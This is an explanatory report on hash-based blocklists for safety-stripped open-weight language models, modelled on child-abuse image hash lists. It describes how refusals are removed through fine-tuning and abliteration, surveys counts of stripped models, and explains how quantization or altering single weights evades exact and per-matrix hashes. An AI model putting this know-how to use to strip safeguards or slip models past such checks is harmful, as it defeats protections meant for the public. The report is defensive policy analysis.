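# Blocklists of Known Safety-Stripped AI Models and the Weight Fingerprints They Would Need

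## What a blocklist of safety-stripped models would do

A blocklist of safety-stripped AI models would be a shared list of language models altered so that they no longer refuse harmful requests. A company that runs models for its customers could check every uploaded model against the list and reject those that match. The idea comes from child protection, where online platforms have for years compared uploaded pictures with lists of known abuse photographs. Applying it to AI raises the technical problem of how to recognise a copy of a model, and the more basic question of how much harm a company prevents by doing so.

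### Open weights and refusals

A language model produces text by running its input through a very large set of learned numbers, its weights, which WYSU (2026), a public radio station, likens to the knobs and dials of a machine. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, so users reach the model only through the developer's service, and the developer can change or withdraw it. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights as a file. Anyone with enough computing power can run, adapt and share that file, and nobody can recall it, as *Guardrails Under Test* (2026), an article in the counterterrorism journal CTC Sentinel, points out. The article also defends open release on the grounds that organisations choose such models for cost, privacy and control over their own systems.

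Many people who use open-weight models do not own the machines to run them, so they use a host, a company that stores or runs models uploaded by others. The blocklist would apply at import, when a customer uploads weights for the host to run.

Before releasing a chat model, developers usually train it further to follow instructions and to decline harmful ones. This training changes the model's weights. A developer or host can also filter requests and answers, but the filter is separate software that isn't included with the weights. Anyone who downloads the weights therefore gets both the model's abilities and its refusals, and can try to remove the refusals.

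People commonly strip a model's safety training in two ways. The first is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on selected examples, in this case ones that teach it to comply with requests it would have refused. *Guardrails Under Test* cites work that cut the refusal rate of a 70-billion-parameter model to roughly one percent for less than $200.

The second way, abliteration, needs no examples of harmful answers. It is based on a finding by Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024). A model's internal activity is a long list of numbers, which one can picture as a point in a space of many dimensions. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* reports that in each of 13 open chat models, with up to 72 billion parameters, one direction in this space controlled refusal. Erasing it mostly stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, while adding it made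 them refuse harmless ones. One model declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying the information could be dangerous. Abliteration deletes this direction from the weights, which makes the change permanent.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) compared the direction that separates refused harmful requests from answered harmless ones with the direction found in harmless requests that a model wrongly refuses. Their similarity was only about 0.21, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. So two people who strip the same model may change it in different ways.

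Both methods work on most models that researchers have tried. A team led by the University of Waterloo and the non-profit FAR.AI tested 21 leading open-weight models and could tamper with all of them, according to the university's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*. Modified models comply with far more unsafe requests than unmodified ones. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) tested 20 representative modified models alongside unmodified ones, and the unmodified models complied with 19.2% of unsafe requests. The modified models in that study complied with 74.1%, according to 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a survey of the models in circulation. The two stripped models in the CTC Sentinel test complied with 89% and 100% of requests, but that is a small sample.

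The people who make and share these models have a vocabulary that a blocklist would have to use:

- A **derivative** is any model that someone made by altering the weights of a published base model. The word covers a hospital's version tuned on medical notes as well as a safety-stripped one.
- An **adapter** is a small file of weight changes, often of a type known as LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which software applies on top of the base model. A customer can upload the adapter alone and leave the host to supply the rest.
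- A **merge** combines the weights of several models, for example by averaging them. 10a Labs notes that people blend stripped models with others to improve abilities such as reasoning.
- **Quantization** stores the weights at lower precision, much as one might round prices to the nearest dollar, so that the model fits on a smaller machine.
- A **redistribution** is a repackaged copy of an existing derivative, usually quantized, whose behaviour the repackager has not altered further.

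Quantization changes nearly every number in the file but leaves the model's behaviour much the same. Any method for recognising known models has to handle this, and image platforms have long faced a similar problem.

### How a known-image list works

Two of the main list keepers are the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) in the United States. Their systems follow much the same steps.

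1. **Confirmation.** Pictures reach the IWF through public reports, searches by its own analysts and a UK Home Office database. At least two people assess each one independently, according to the IWF's *Image Hash List*. NCMEC's analysts review an item at least three times before listing it, as NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* explains.
2. **Hashing.** Software turns the confirmed picture into a hash, a short code that stands for it. Nobody can rebuild the picture from the code, so a company can hold the list without holding criminal material.
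3. **Sharing.** The list keeper gives the codes to member companies. IWF members download them under licence or use them through a Microsoft cloud service, and the charity updates the list daily.
4. **Comparison.** The platform computes the hash of each upload and looks for it in the list. If it finds a match, it can block the upload without an employee having to look at the picture.

Google's *Transparency Report* says the company also hashes newly found material and contributes the hashes to NCMEC's database, so that a discovery on one platform can help the others. American companies can choose whether to use NCMEC's list, but federal law requires them to report abuse material once they know of it. In Britain, codes of practice under the Online Safety Act require services to use hash matching.

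By the end of 2025, the IWF's list held 3,224,085 hashes, of 3,049,074 images and 175,011 videos, and 54 members subscribed to it, according to the IWF's *All-time hash data*. In its first months, the list covered just under 19,000 images and five companies used it (IWF, 2015). NCMEC was sharing over 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies at the end of 2025.

Lists of this kind are useful because the same material keeps reappearing. In 2025, companies sent NCMEC 29.4 million images, of which 13.9 million were unique, and 26.3 million videos, of which 7.3 million were unique.

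### Two kinds of hash

The IWF issues its hashes in several formats, which belong to two families. One family is cryptographic hashes, of which SHA-256 is the usual choice. SHA-256 turns a file into a 256-bit code, and changing a single bit of the file produces a completely different code. In practice, two different files never share a code, so a match effectively proves that the files are identical. But if someone saves a listed picture again at a slightly different quality, the new file has a different code and won't match the list.

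A perceptual hash starts from how the picture looks. Microsoft's PhotoDNA describes an image by a row of 144 numbers, and PDQ, from Facebook, by a 256-bit code. A small change to the picture should produce a small change in the code, so the platform asks how far apart two codes lie rather than whether they are equal. Yang, Liu and colleagues, in *CERTPHASH*, write the rule as

$$D(f(x_i), f(x_j)) \le \Delta$$

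where $f(x_i)$ and $f(x_j)$ are the hashes of two images, $D$ measures the distance between them and $\Delta$ is a threshold that the operator sets. PDQ and SHA-256 codes have the same length, but only with PDQ does it mean anything that two codes differ in a few bits.

The threshold introduces errors that are rare with a cryptographic hash. If the operator sets it low, a modest edit moves a listed picture out of range, which Yang and colleagues call evasion, and if the operator sets it high, innocent pictures start to match. An attacker can also cause a collision by altering an innocent picture until it matches a listed one, which can get legitimate content blocked or flood the system with false alarms.

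Sources disagree about how much editing a perceptual hash can withstand. The IWF tells prospective members that PhotoDNA still finds a match after someone resizes, crops or recolours an image. Yang and colleagues cite research in which random crops and ordinary JPEG compression disturbed both PhotoDNA and PDQ, and deliberate attacks defeated them. Both accounts could be true if most people who repost abuse images make only light changes, which would also explain why platforms still rely on a tool that researchers can beat. Yang and colleagues trained their own hash, with a mathematical guarantee against evasion for every image they tested and against collision for 95%, but only for edits that changed no pixel value by more than 8 out of 255.

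### The same chain for models

Applied to AI models, the scheme has five steps, starting with a catalogue entry. A list keeper, the body responsible for the list, finds a derivative, identifies its base model and confirms that somebody removed its refusals on purpose. This is harder than confirming a photograph, which an assessor can judge by looking at it. For a model, the assessor has to send a set of test requests, and the result is a rate of compliance. Since ordinary models already comply with a fair share of unsafe requests, the list keeper needs either a rule for how much compliance is too much or evidence of what the maker did. Such evidence is often easy to find, because many makers advertise the alteration in the model's name.

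The list keeper could publish a SHA-256 hash of each model file, but that would catch only exact copies. Catching quantized copies would require a compact fingerprint that stays nearly the same when the weights change slightly, similar to what PhotoDNA computes for pictures. PhotoDNA summarises a picture's appearance, but it is less obvious whether a model's fingerprint should summarise the weights as a whole or only the edit that removed the refusals.

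When a customer uploads a model, the host computes the same kind of fingerprint for it and compares the result with the list. The comparison is the easy part once the fingerprint exists, but if the upload contains only an adapter, the host has much less to measure than with a full set of weights.

A host that finds a match can simply refuse the upload, but it also has milder options. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) describes how one host went from considering a milder option to blocking a model. In 2022 a YouTuber uploaded a language model trained on posts from a 4chan board notorious for hate speech to Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. The company's chief executive first proposed keeping the model online with more disclaimers and without the features that let visitors try or deploy it with one click. Staff later blocked access to it.

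Finally, a blocklist needs an appeals process, both for a customer whose harmless model happens to resemble a listed one and for a researcher who studies stripped models. Appeals like the researcher's would come up because many uses of these models aren't clearly malicious. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that used or recommended stripped models, and classed a quarter of them as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous. A language model did the sorting and nobody checked its precision, so the proportions are rough.

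Existing child-protection lists do not serve as blocklists of safety-stripped models. The IWF's *Generative AI Model Providers* offers AI companies a list of known abuse images to keep out of uploads and training data. This list screens images rather than models, though a hash list of image-generating models already exists.

### An item and a capability

Each viewing of an abuse photograph harms the child in it again, so a platform that blocks one copy prevents a definite harm, even if a thousand copies remain elsewhere. NCMEC describes one child whose images have circulated for 20 years and have appeared more than 1.4 million times in the material it receives. Blocking an old image remains just as worthwhile when new ones are made.

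A host that blocks a stripped language model prevents someone from writing malware or planning an attack with AI help only if that person does not get the same help from another model. Blocking one model is a small obstacle, because another can be made from the same base model and often already has been. Nine of the ten base models studied in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) already had public refusal-removed versions made by other people. Stripped models are also appearing faster. 10a Labs, which counted 3,471 original stripped models on Hugging Face up to March 2026, estimates that makers published about 89 a month before a tool automated abliteration in late 2025 and about 338 a month afterwards.

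The difficulty, according to Gorwa and Veale, is that an AI model can be both a container of content and an open-ended tool. An image generator tuned to produce abuse pictures is more like a container, and they note that British law on such pictures also covers data that could be converted into one. A safety-stripped chat model is more like a tool. It contains little that is criminal in itself, and it is dangerous because it will help with requests of all kinds.

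The case for a blocklist therefore has to be that it would make stripped models less convenient to use, and there is some evidence that convenience matters. 10a Labs found that the number of applications built on stripped models began to climb in mid-2025, months before the surge in new models, as ready-packaged versions became easy to install. Developers seem to use whatever is easy to get. If hosts refused the best-known stripped models, some customers would give up and others would spend an afternoon making or finding a substitute. Nobody has measured how many would do each.

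A model's size also affects how much a blocklist could do. About 41% of the stripped models and copies that 10a Labs catalogued have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop or a home graphics card, so their users don't need a host. By contrast, *Guardrails Under Test* calls the size of a 2.8-trillion-parameter model a logistics barrier that falls once somebody with the means decides to serve the model, and most people would rely on a host to do that.

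## How many safety-stripped models there are and which could be listed

Most of the stripped models that people can download are on Hugging Face, so a list keeper would start there. Each upload gets its own repository, a page that holds the model's files and usually a description called a model card. Several groups have counted the repositories that hold stripped models, with totals from about 3,500 to more than 15,000. They counted different things, only some of which belong on a blocklist. A list keeper also needs to know how often a model that its maker advertises as stripped has really lost its refusals.

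### The 10a Labs count

The count that suits a blocklist best is the one by 10a Labs, because it separates models that somebody altered from copies that somebody only repackaged. The researchers searched Hugging Face for 55 terms, some of them Chinese or Japanese, and collected everything from 15 accounts that they knew to be prolific. This gave them 17,727 repositories from January 2024 to early March 2026. They then had GPT-5 sort each repository, in a single pass, into one of five classes. GPT-5 rejected 5,367 of them, or 30%, as false hits. The other 12,360 were:

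- 3,471 original stripped models
- 8,164 redistributions, mostly in formats that suit home computers
- 547 merges
- 178 malicious datasets, which are training material and so outside the scope of a list of models

Nobody compared GPT-5's decisions with a human's. 10a Labs did not measure how many of the 3,471 are truly stripped models, or how many stripped models the search missed. The figures leave out private repositories and other sites, such as China's ModelScope. They also count repositories, so the same weights uploaded by two accounts count twice.

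Many people make stripped models, but few repackage them in bulk. At least 1,055 accounts had published an original stripped model, and 61% of those had published only one. Three accounts made 52% of the 8,164 redistributions, and the largest made 36% by itself. That account takes public requests for models in specific formats. Another of the three has published more than 26,000 models, of which 10a Labs counted only 364 as copies of stripped ones. A host that refused everything from that account would turn away many harmless models.

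The second-largest redistributor had published 936 copies, 11% of the total. After 10a Labs collected its data, either Hugging Face or the account's owner removed the account and its models, but 10a Labs doesn't say which. It says that copies persist elsewhere, which is likely because anyone could have downloaded them, but it doesn't say how many. If a list keeper had not yet hashed those 936 repositories, it could no longer get the files from Hugging Face, while a customer who had saved one could still upload it to a host. A list keeper therefore has to collect files soon after they appear.

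The tool that automated abliteration reduced it to a single command. 10a Labs found no models made with the tool in October 2025, but found 132 in November, 55.5% of that month's originals. The number of accounts making originals grew from about 640 to more than 1,055. The tool probably doesn't explain the whole rise in output. It accounted for 54% of originals in the first quarter of 2026, so at 338 originals a month, about 155 came from other methods, still well above the old rate of about 89. Some of those 155 could also have been made with the tool, because 21% of all originals give no indication of how they were altered.

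### How long the list would be

A list of exact hashes needs an entry for every file, because repackaging a model changes the file. The originals and redistributions fill 11,635 repositories, and one repository can hold the same model at several levels of precision. If each repository held five files on average (a guess, for illustration), the list would have about 58,000 entries. The SHA-256 hashes, at 32 bytes each, would take up less than two megabytes. The IWF's image list is more than 50 times as long, so the length of an exact list is no obstacle.

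With a fingerprint that survived repackaging, a blocklist would need only one entry for each original, or 3,471 in total. It would need 4,018 if every merge had to have its own entry. The main advantage is that the list would be easier to keep up to date. 10a Labs counted between 879 and 1,077 uploads a month in early 2026, so an exact-match list would have to add about 30 repositories a day, while a list of originals would add about 11. That is still a lot if someone has to confirm each one. At 338 originals a month, the list would grow by more in a year than the total 10a Labs found in the 26 months it covered.

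A list keeper could start with the most copied models. Other accounts had redistributed one producer's 192 originals roughly 1,800 times. If the fingerprint worked, 192 entries would cover about 17% of all originals and redistributions in the study.

Download counts are another guide to which models to list. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* attributes 85.8% of all tracked downloads to 20 accounts. It warns against treating downloads as a count of users, because Hugging Face counts a new download each time someone fetches the model to a fresh machine. In the same study, 47.5% of the repositories were marked as quantized, but these drew only 10.1% of downloads. 10a Labs, however, found that application developers favour quantized copies. Of the GitHub applications it studied, 43% mention Ollama, a program with its own registry of ready-packaged models, and 14% mention direct downloads from Hugging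 Face. Both findings could hold if many people get their quantized copies from Ollama, because Hugging Face doesn't count those downloads.

None of these figures covers the models customers upload to hosts, which are the ones a check at import would cover. The closest evidence comes from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to models from many hosts. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* reports that one of the 529 models offered there in October 2025 was uncensored. Private uploads would not appear in that catalogue, so the true share at hosts could be higher.

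### Why other counts differ

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, reported 11,598 "uncensored" models on Hugging Face as of July 2025, eight months before the 10a Labs data ends. They gathered 17,104 models, mainly by searching for words such as "uncensored" and for the names of well-known models. They then built a graph linking each model to the models and datasets used to make it, and trained a program to classify each model based on its neighbours in the graph. For example, a model fine-tuned from an uncensored model on a toxic dataset is probably uncensored too.

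Lin and colleagues' total is high partly because 8,647 of the models, or 74.5%, are compressed copies. They also count any model without proper content filtering and ethical safeguards as uncensored, even if nobody removed them. The most downloaded model in their count, with almost 20 million downloads, is Mistral-7B-v0.1, a base model that its developer released without training it to refuse. Lin and colleagues note that it has no moderation mechanisms. The top ten also includes four other such base models, gpt-j-6b and three sizes of gpt-neo. Together, these five models account for about 50 million downloads, out of roughly 179 million for the whole set, estimated by multiplying the average by the number of models.

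None of the five belongs on a list of safety-stripped derivatives, since they had no refusals to strip. Listing Mistral-7B-v0.1 would also be a serious practical mistake, because many harmless models are derived from it.

*Uncensored AI in the Wild* covers 8,608 repositories from 1,303 accounts up to 9 September 2025, before the automated tool appeared. Its search terms include "roleplay", "jailbreak" and "unlock", and it keeps ambiguous cases. A model tuned for role-play may refuse to give bomb-making instructions as firmly as its base model does. If false hits were as common as in the 10a Labs search, about 2,600 of the 8,608 would be false hits, though the rate may differ because the two searches used different terms. More than half (53.5%) hold files in GGUF, a format for running models on home computers, so redistributions also make up much of this count.

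Other totals cover only abliterated models. Orr (2026), in *One Pass to Break Them All*, a report for the security company Alice, counted over 4,800 models tagged "abliterated", with 3.5 million downloads. By the end of May, Hugging Face listed over 6,000, compared with about 600 in 2024, according to NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*. The law firm Akerman reports that the creator of the automated tool claims more than 3,500 variants and 13 million downloads for that tool alone. The claimed downloads are nearly four times Orr's total for all abliterated models two months earlier, which is hard to explain. One possible reason is that many makers don't use the tag Orr relied on.

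| Source | Data up to | What it counts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | Originals, redistributions, merges and datasets | 12,360 |
| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | Models without safeguards, including plain base models | 11,598 |
| *Uncensored AI in the Wild* | September 2025 | Repositories that match keywords, including "roleplay" | 8,608 |
| NPR | May 2026 | Abliterated models on Hugging Face | over 6,000 |
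| Orr | March 2026 | Models with the tag "abliterated" | over 4,800 |
| Akerman | May 2026 | Variants made with one tool, by its creator's count | over 3,500 |

The largest total comes from an open online catalogue whose operator claims to track more than 15,000 abliterated models by more than 3,600 authors. It includes every quantized copy and some models stripped by fine-tuning, so its scope is close to that of the 10a Labs originals and redistributions combined. The 10a Labs total of 11,635 repositories would pass 15,000 in about four months at the pace of early 2026. The catalogue's operator updates it every hour and records file hashes, so the data for an exact list already exists, though a list keeper would still have to confirm each candidate.

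### Labels that mislead

Names and model cards are the easiest evidence to collect, but they are often wrong. In *Gemma 4 E4B*, the developer DreamFast compared the weights of 23 popular variants of a small Google model, chosen as abliterated versions, with the original's. Four of the 23 weren't abliterations. One of these four was described as having an uncensored lineage but complied with 123 of 400 harmful requests, exactly as many as Google's own model did. Among the rest, two pairs had identical or almost identical weights under different names. A blocklist based on the labels would have had 23 entries instead of the 17 needed, and four of the extra six would have blocked models that nobody had abliterated. The comparison is one developer's work, has not been peer reviewed, and covers variants of only one base model, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere.

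Other models are stripped although their descriptions don't say so. Lin and colleagues describe one, with "Toxic" in its name, whose card gave no details about censorship but listed a dataset of harmful content among its training data. In their tests, it answered 92.7% of harmful requests without a refusal. Conversely, their program wrongly labelled Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, which Meta had trained for safety, as uncensored because its card warns about the risks of its output.

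Lin and colleagues also tested simpler methods on 2,436 models that they had already labelled. Searching the metadata for telltale words got 74% of them right, and having a language model read the metadata got 85% right. 10a Labs used a newer language model, which may do better, but nobody has measured its accuracy. The graph method got 98.9% right. However, the labels used as the correct answers came from tags, directories and descriptions, so the test measures how well the method reproduces what people wrote about the models, not how the models behave.

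### What a refusal test measures

The result of a refusal test depends heavily on how the tester counts refusals. Lin and colleagues searched each answer for 227 stock phrases of refusal. The 84 uncensored models they sampled gave answers without any of these phrases 69% of the time on average, compared with 23% for the 22 censored models. But Orr found that stripped models often open with a warning that something is dangerous and then supply it anyway. A phrase search could count such an answer as a refusal, and it could also count gibberish as compliance.

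Having a language model judge the answers works better, if the judge is good. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* compared several judges with its author's own labels for 300 answers, which recorded whether the model had complied. GPT-5 agreed with him 99.7% of the time and Llama 3.3 only 68.3%. Partial answers also count as compliance in that study but as refusals in Orr's. The published version of *Uncensored AI in the Wild* gives a compliance rate of 80.0% for its modified models, replacing the 74.1% that 10a Labs took from the preprint.

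The choice of requests matters as much. A quarter of the 400 requests in DreamFast's test ask for copyrighted text, and Google's original model complied with all of them. Its compliance rate is 30.8% including those requests and 7.7% excluding them. Even identical weights can get different scores, as one of the duplicate pairs complied with 397 requests under one name and 394 under the other.

No fixed compliance threshold would cleanly separate stripped models from unmodified ones. Orr tested a model that its maker had deliberately trained to drop its restrictions, and it still refused 47 of 110 requests. Models from the same family powered 30% of the GitHub applications that 10a Labs identified, so a list without them would miss much of what developers use. An unmodified model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 39% of the unsafe requests in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*. A threshold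 low enough to catch the model Orr tested would come close to catching DeepSeek's too.

Comparing a model with its base model on the same requests is more informative. The abliterated models that Lin and colleagues tested answered without a refusal phrase 68% of the time, compared with 12.5% for their base models. For merges, the figures were close, at 66% and 62%, because the merged models were mostly uncensored already. To see the difference, the list keeper would have to trace a merge back to the developer's original release.

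A refusal test also can't show how much harm a model could do. Orr notes that a model may comply with a request but give wrong or useless instructions. *Guardrails Under Test* uses "complied" to mean only that the model went along with the user, and warns that stripped models can perform worse than the originals. A small model that makes up a false recipe for a nerve agent can therefore score the same as a large model that gives a correct one.

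The test also doesn't show what people do with the model. Two security professionals working with Lin and colleagues reviewed 229 GitHub applications built on uncensored models and judged 14, or 6%, to serve malicious purposes. 10a Labs put the share at a quarter, using a broader definition that included hacking tools. NPR reports that some people use stripped models for cybersecurity research, and that police might use them to simulate terrorist attacks. Whoever runs the list would have to decide whether a harmless use should keep a model off it.

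### What an entry should record

Given these problems, a name and a hash would be too little for an entry that could lead a host to refuse a customer. An entry would need enough evidence for someone else to check the decision:

- The repository's address, the date the list keeper found it, and a hash of each file, along with a stored copy of the weights in case the account disappears.
- The exact base model and version. Without these, nobody can work out what the maker changed. 10a Labs could not identify the origin of 777 of its 12,360 repositories, or 6.3%.
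- The maker's own account of the alteration, including the name, the card and any training datasets, which is evidence of intent.
- A comparison of the weights with those of the base model, which shows whether the maker changed them at all, and whether another entry already covers the same weights.
- Refusal rates for both the derivative and its base model on the same requests, with the test set, the judge and the treatment of half-answers. Empty or garbled answers should have their own count.
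- Links to known redistributions and to the models that went into a merge.

The list keeper could also record how thoroughly it had checked each entry. A host might refuse a model if tests had confirmed the alteration, but ask the customer about a model listed only because of its name.

Testing looks practical for small models. DreamFast needed 12 hours on one consumer graphics card to generate 24 models' answers to 400 requests. Comparing the weights of 23 variants took 52 minutes without a graphics card. At half an hour per model, generating answers from a month's 338 new originals would take about seven days on one card, plus the time to judge the answers. Larger models would take longer and need more expensive machines. The first step may take more labour, because somebody still has to identify the base model for every upload whose card doesn't name one.

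## Exact file hashes and the model hash lists already in use

The simplest check a host could run at import is to hash every uploaded file and look for the hash in a list. This has a weakness for language models because people often change model files for reasons unrelated to hiding them, and any change produces a new hash. Some companies already block image-generating models this way, and their experience gives some idea of what exact matching can catch.

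### Hashing a model file

SHA-256 processes a file 64 bytes at a time, mixing each block into a running 256-bit value that becomes the hash at the end. The hash doesn't depend on the file's name, so a renamed copy still matches. A model with 8 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up about 16 gigabytes, and a server can usually hash that in under a minute. Looking up the result takes a fraction of a second, even in a list with millions of entries. Civitai, where people share image-generating models, already uses SHA-256 to identify every model on its site, according to *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, an investigation by the technology news outlet 404 Media.

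A model file's hash can change even when the model's weights stay the same. In safetensors, a common format, the file begins with a header that gives the name, shape and number format of each weight matrix, and can also hold free-text notes. Adding a licence notice there changes the hash without changing the model. Makers also usually split a large model into several files to make it easier to download, and saving it again in 10-gigabyte pieces instead of 5-gigabyte ones produces files with new hashes.

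Changing the number format can alter the weights slightly. In 32-bit format, a weight of 0.1 becomes 0.1000000015. In the two common 16-bit formats, it becomes about 0.10010 (bfloat16) or 0.09998 (float16). Expanding bfloat16 weights to 32 bits loses nothing, but it doubles the length of the file and so changes the hash.

Quantization loses much more precision. One common four-bit scheme divides the weights into groups of 32, stores one scaling factor per group and rounds each weight to one of 16 levels.

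These changes are common in stripped models. Redistributions outnumber originals by more than two to one in the 10a Labs count, and a list of only the originals' file hashes would miss nearly all the redistributions.

### Hashing the weights instead of the file

A list keeper can avoid some of these problems by having the host's software convert each weight matrix to a standard form and hash it separately. Splitting the model into files differently or editing its metadata does not change the hashes. The standard form has to fix the order of the rows as well as the number format, because some conversion programs rearrange rows to suit the software that will run the model.

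The list keeper then has to leave out every block of weights that the maker didn't change. The 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1, for example, has 291 blocks. Abliteration usually edits only the matrices that write into the model's internal activity, typically two in each of the 32 layers, or 64 in total. The other 227 blocks would be identical to Meta's, so a list that included them would also match Meta's model and every harmless derivative that left them unchanged.

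If an uploader has shortened 32-bit weights to 16 bits, nobody can recover the lost digits, so the standard form has to use the coarser format. Suppose the list keeper rounds everything to bfloat16. A 32-bit original will then match a copy saved directly as bfloat16, but not one first saved as float16, because the software has rounded that copy's weights twice. Float16 keeps three more binary digits than bfloat16 for weights of ordinary size, so after the first rounding about one weight in eight lies exactly halfway between two bfloat16 values. The second rounding sends half of those the wrong way. Roughly one weight in 16 therefore ends up different, and a single different weight is enough to change the matrix's hash. The list keeper could store a second set of hashes for copies that went through float16, and there are few enough such conversion routes to make this practical.

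Per-matrix hashing fails on quantized models because the rounding is too coarse for the host to recover the numbers that the list keeper hashed. It also fails for any matrix that someone has trained further or averaged with a matrix from another model. An uploader could deliberately avoid a match by changing one number in each listed matrix, with no noticeable effect on the model.

The list keeper can make the quantized copies itself by running the popular conversion programs on each original at their popular settings, then hash the results. This works because the same program with the same settings will normally produce the same numbers each time. Ten common versions of each original that 10a Labs counted would come to about 35,000 versions to hash, which would take a lot of computing but wouldn't be difficult. The list keeper could also skip the computing for many models by collecting the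 versions already in circulation, since a few accounts publish most of them.

This remedy fails when the list keeper can't guess the settings. Many repackagers run a sample of text through the model to see which weights matter most and round those more carefully, so a different sample gives different rounded weights. A new version of the conversion program may also round differently. The list keeper also needs a copy of the original, which it may not have if the maker withdrew it or never published it. These limits matter less for a host that accepts only full-precision weights, because its customers would have no reason to upload a quantized file.

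### Thorn's categories and its list of hashes

The main precedent for a blocklist of AI models comes from child protection. Thorn's *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024) is a set of guidelines that Thorn, a child-safety non-profit, wrote with another non-profit, All Tech Is Human, and seven companies, including Civitai and Hugging Face. In it, Thorn sorts image and video models by whether they can produce sexual abuse images of children. Category 1 models can't. Category 2 models can, and Thorn divides them into three groups:

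- **2a:** models that produce such images when a user explicitly asks for them.
- **2b:** models that produce them inadvertently, without an explicit request.
- **2c:** models that somebody has optimised specifically to produce them.

Thorn asks hosts to remove 2c models outright. If a model turns out to be in 2a or 2b, the host should take it down until someone has fixed it. If nobody can fix it, the host should stop people from downloading it but can still run it on its own servers and filter requests there.

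British law draws a similar line. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 criminalises programs made with the intention of creating child abuse images, not every program capable of creating them (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026, *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI*). A safety-stripped derivative is closest to 2c, because it is also a model that somebody altered for a purpose. An unmodified chat model that answers some harmful requests is more like 2a, and Thorn's approach would be to fix or restrict it, not ban it.

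Some 2c models have known cryptographic hashes. Thorn asks hosts and social platforms to detect and remove files that match these hashes, and asks search engines to remove links to 2c models. It rates the likely impact as significant and notes that this depends on trusted sources for the hashes. It also suggests that companies contribute to a shared dataset of 2c models.

Thorn keeps its own dataset of hashes and shares it on request, but warns that it covers only a subset of existing models. It is unclear exactly which models are on the list. Thorn describes them as known Category 2 models, which could include 2a and 2b, but Invoke, a company that uses the list, says they are models verified as optimised for abuse images, which would make them all 2c. The difference could affect many users. Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular general-purpose image model, belongs in Category 2 because it can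 generate abuse images, but a host that blocked it would also block a great deal of legitimate work.

Thorn has more trouble confirming entries than the keeper of a language model list would. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that deliberately generating abuse images is illegal in the United States, even to test a model. Hotlines such as NCMEC and the IWF may hold known abuse images but can't directly test what a model can produce. Police can, though they may lack the money or expertise. Kale and colleagues also describe hash lists of models as reactive and note that finding new entries can mean visiting sites where offenders gather. Someone keeping a list of stripped language models could find most candidates on Hugging Face and test them with ordinary text prompts.

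### What companies say they did

Eleven companies have signed up to the Safety by Design principles, according to Thorn (2025). Hugging Face helped write the guidelines but isn't one of them. The companies agreed to publish their progress, and Thorn collects their answers in regular reports but hasn't verified their figures.

Civitai gave the most detailed account, telling Portnoff and Simpson (2025) in *Safety by Design*, Thorn's first annual report, that it keeps an internal hash list. An entry usually starts with a user's report, which must include evidence that the model generated the offending image. Once Civitai verifies the problem, it removes the model and adds its hash to the list, and its system automatically blocks later uploads of the same file. Civitai also checks the models already on its site against the list every day, in case another user uploaded the same file earlier.

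Between joining the commitments in April 2024 and the annual report a year later, Civitai says it removed 258 models optimised to produce child abuse images and blocked 380 attempts to upload such models. The blocked attempts suggest that people do try to upload listed files unchanged. Civitai doesn't say how many people or models were involved, so one persistent user could account for a large part of the total.

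In October 2024, Civitai reported blocking over 400 attempts, but the later, supposedly cumulative, figure is lower. Between those two reports, Civitai said it couldn't supply the figure because it was updating how it tracked blocked uploads (Portnoff, 2025, *Safety by Design Three-Month Progress Report*). The new method may count differently, but neither Civitai nor Thorn explains the drop.

Removals rose from 183 in the report covering the months to January 2025 to 258 in the annual report. That is about 25 a month, up from the 5 to 10 a month Civitai reported in October 2024. Offenders may have uploaded more models, or Civitai may have become better at finding them. Civitai relied mostly on user reports and didn't test new uploads before hosting them, which it acknowledged could delay detection. The hash list can only block re-uploads of a model that somebody has already noticed.

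Invoke, which sells image-generation software and also publishes a free version, uses Thorn's list. It says it blocks listed models in both versions and, whenever Thorn adds entries, checks the models that customers have already uploaded to its paid service. It has never had a match. This could be because nobody tried to upload a listed model to a paid service that monitors prompts and reports abuse, because the list was too short, or because people had altered their copies. Invoke also wouldn't see matches in the free version, which runs on users' own machines and sends no data back.

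The other companies' reports contain little about model hashes. Anthropic, Metaphysic, Mistral AI and OpenAI said they didn't host other people's models, so they had nothing to check. In the annual report's section on harmful tools, Google described removing web links from its search results, and Meta described its rules against apps and advertisements for "nudifying" photographs. Amazon, Microsoft and Stability AI referred readers to their own transparency reports, so the Thorn report has no figures from them. Amazon and Microsoft run large cloud businesses, and Amazon hosts other developers' models, so their experience with imports would have been especially useful.

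In *Safety by Design* (2025), a summary of the first year, the non-profit Thorn counted the removal of hundreds of purpose-built models as a success. It also complained that sites hosting other people's models don't consistently evaluate uploads before publishing them.

### The models that moved to Hugging Face

In May 2025, Civitai banned models designed to recreate real people's likenesses, which users had used to make nonconsensual sexual images. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that the company cited pressure from payment processors and new legislation. Civitai gave the original uploaders a short time before removing the models. A group of users organised on Discord to save them, and someone shared a program that copied models from Civitai to Hugging Face in batches.

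The copies had names such as "LORA" and "Test model", so searching Hugging Face for a celebrity's name wouldn't find them. The archivists built a separate website to make them findable. A visitor could enter a model's old name, old Civitai link or SHA-256 hash, and the site would show what the model did and link to one or more copies on Hugging Face.

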